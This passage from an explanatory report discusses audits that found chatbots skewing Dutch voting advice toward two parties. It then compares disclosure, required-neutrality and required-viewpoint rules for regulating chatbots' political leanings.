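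How often an accurate chatbot would name the two favored parties depends on the views that the testers gave it, so the 56 percent should not be compared with the share of seats those parties won, which was 31 percent (46 of 150). If an auditor wrote the same number of voter profiles for each of ten parties, any two of those parties would together make up 20 percent of an accurate adviser's recommendations. The result for the CDA is better evidence of a fault, because the right answer was known.

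A left-right score would have missed much of this distortion because the errors favored one party on each side. The Danish researchers' test of voting advice had a similar result. This is probably because models have more information about prominent parties with clear identities, although neither test established the cause. Nobody seems to have steered the chatbots towards this result, so the FTC's theory wouldn't cover it. A European regulator could still treat it as a risk to elections if it occurred on a designated service. The Dutch authority advised people not to use chatbots for voting advice and urged the companies to prevent that use.

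### Disclosure, neutrality or a required viewpoint

Governments have three ways to regulate a chatbot's politics. The duty to manage risks that the EU imposes on companies falls between the first two, because companies must deal with harmful effects but choose many of the measures themselves.

| | Disclosure | Required neutrality | Required viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Reveal any lean it has built in | Avoid favoring a side | Support positions chosen by the state |
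| Example | The FTC's proposed cure for deception | US federal purchasing rules | China's content rules |
| What an enforcer compares | The product with the company's claims | The answers with a political center | The answers with official positions |
| Unintended lean | Mostly escapes | Can be a violation | Can be a violation |
| Main danger | Users ignore the notice | Officials choose the center | Users lose access to criticism of the state |

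A rule that requires a particular viewpoint is the easiest kind to enforce, because officials can write down the permitted answers. It also harms users the most, because they can't choose a product that gives different answers. US courts would almost certainly reject such a rule if it applied to private companies.

A government can reasonably require neutrality in a chatbot it buys for its own staff, since any customer can specify what it wants. Requiring every chatbot to be neutral would ban Commonweal, whose users know its leanings. Officials would also have to choose among standards of neutrality, and the same answer can pass one and fail another.

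Disclosure limited to facts, such as the text of a system prompt, avoids both problems. The FTC's proposal is riskier because a company that can't tell what counts as accurate might make its chatbot blander to avoid an investigation. The proposal would then work as a neutrality rule, with the FTC's current members deciding what neutral means.

Disclosure may also protect users less than its supporters hope. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, recognizing a chatbot's bias seemed to give people little protection. A notice can still help people choose between products before they start a conversation, and auditors can test the instruction it discloses.
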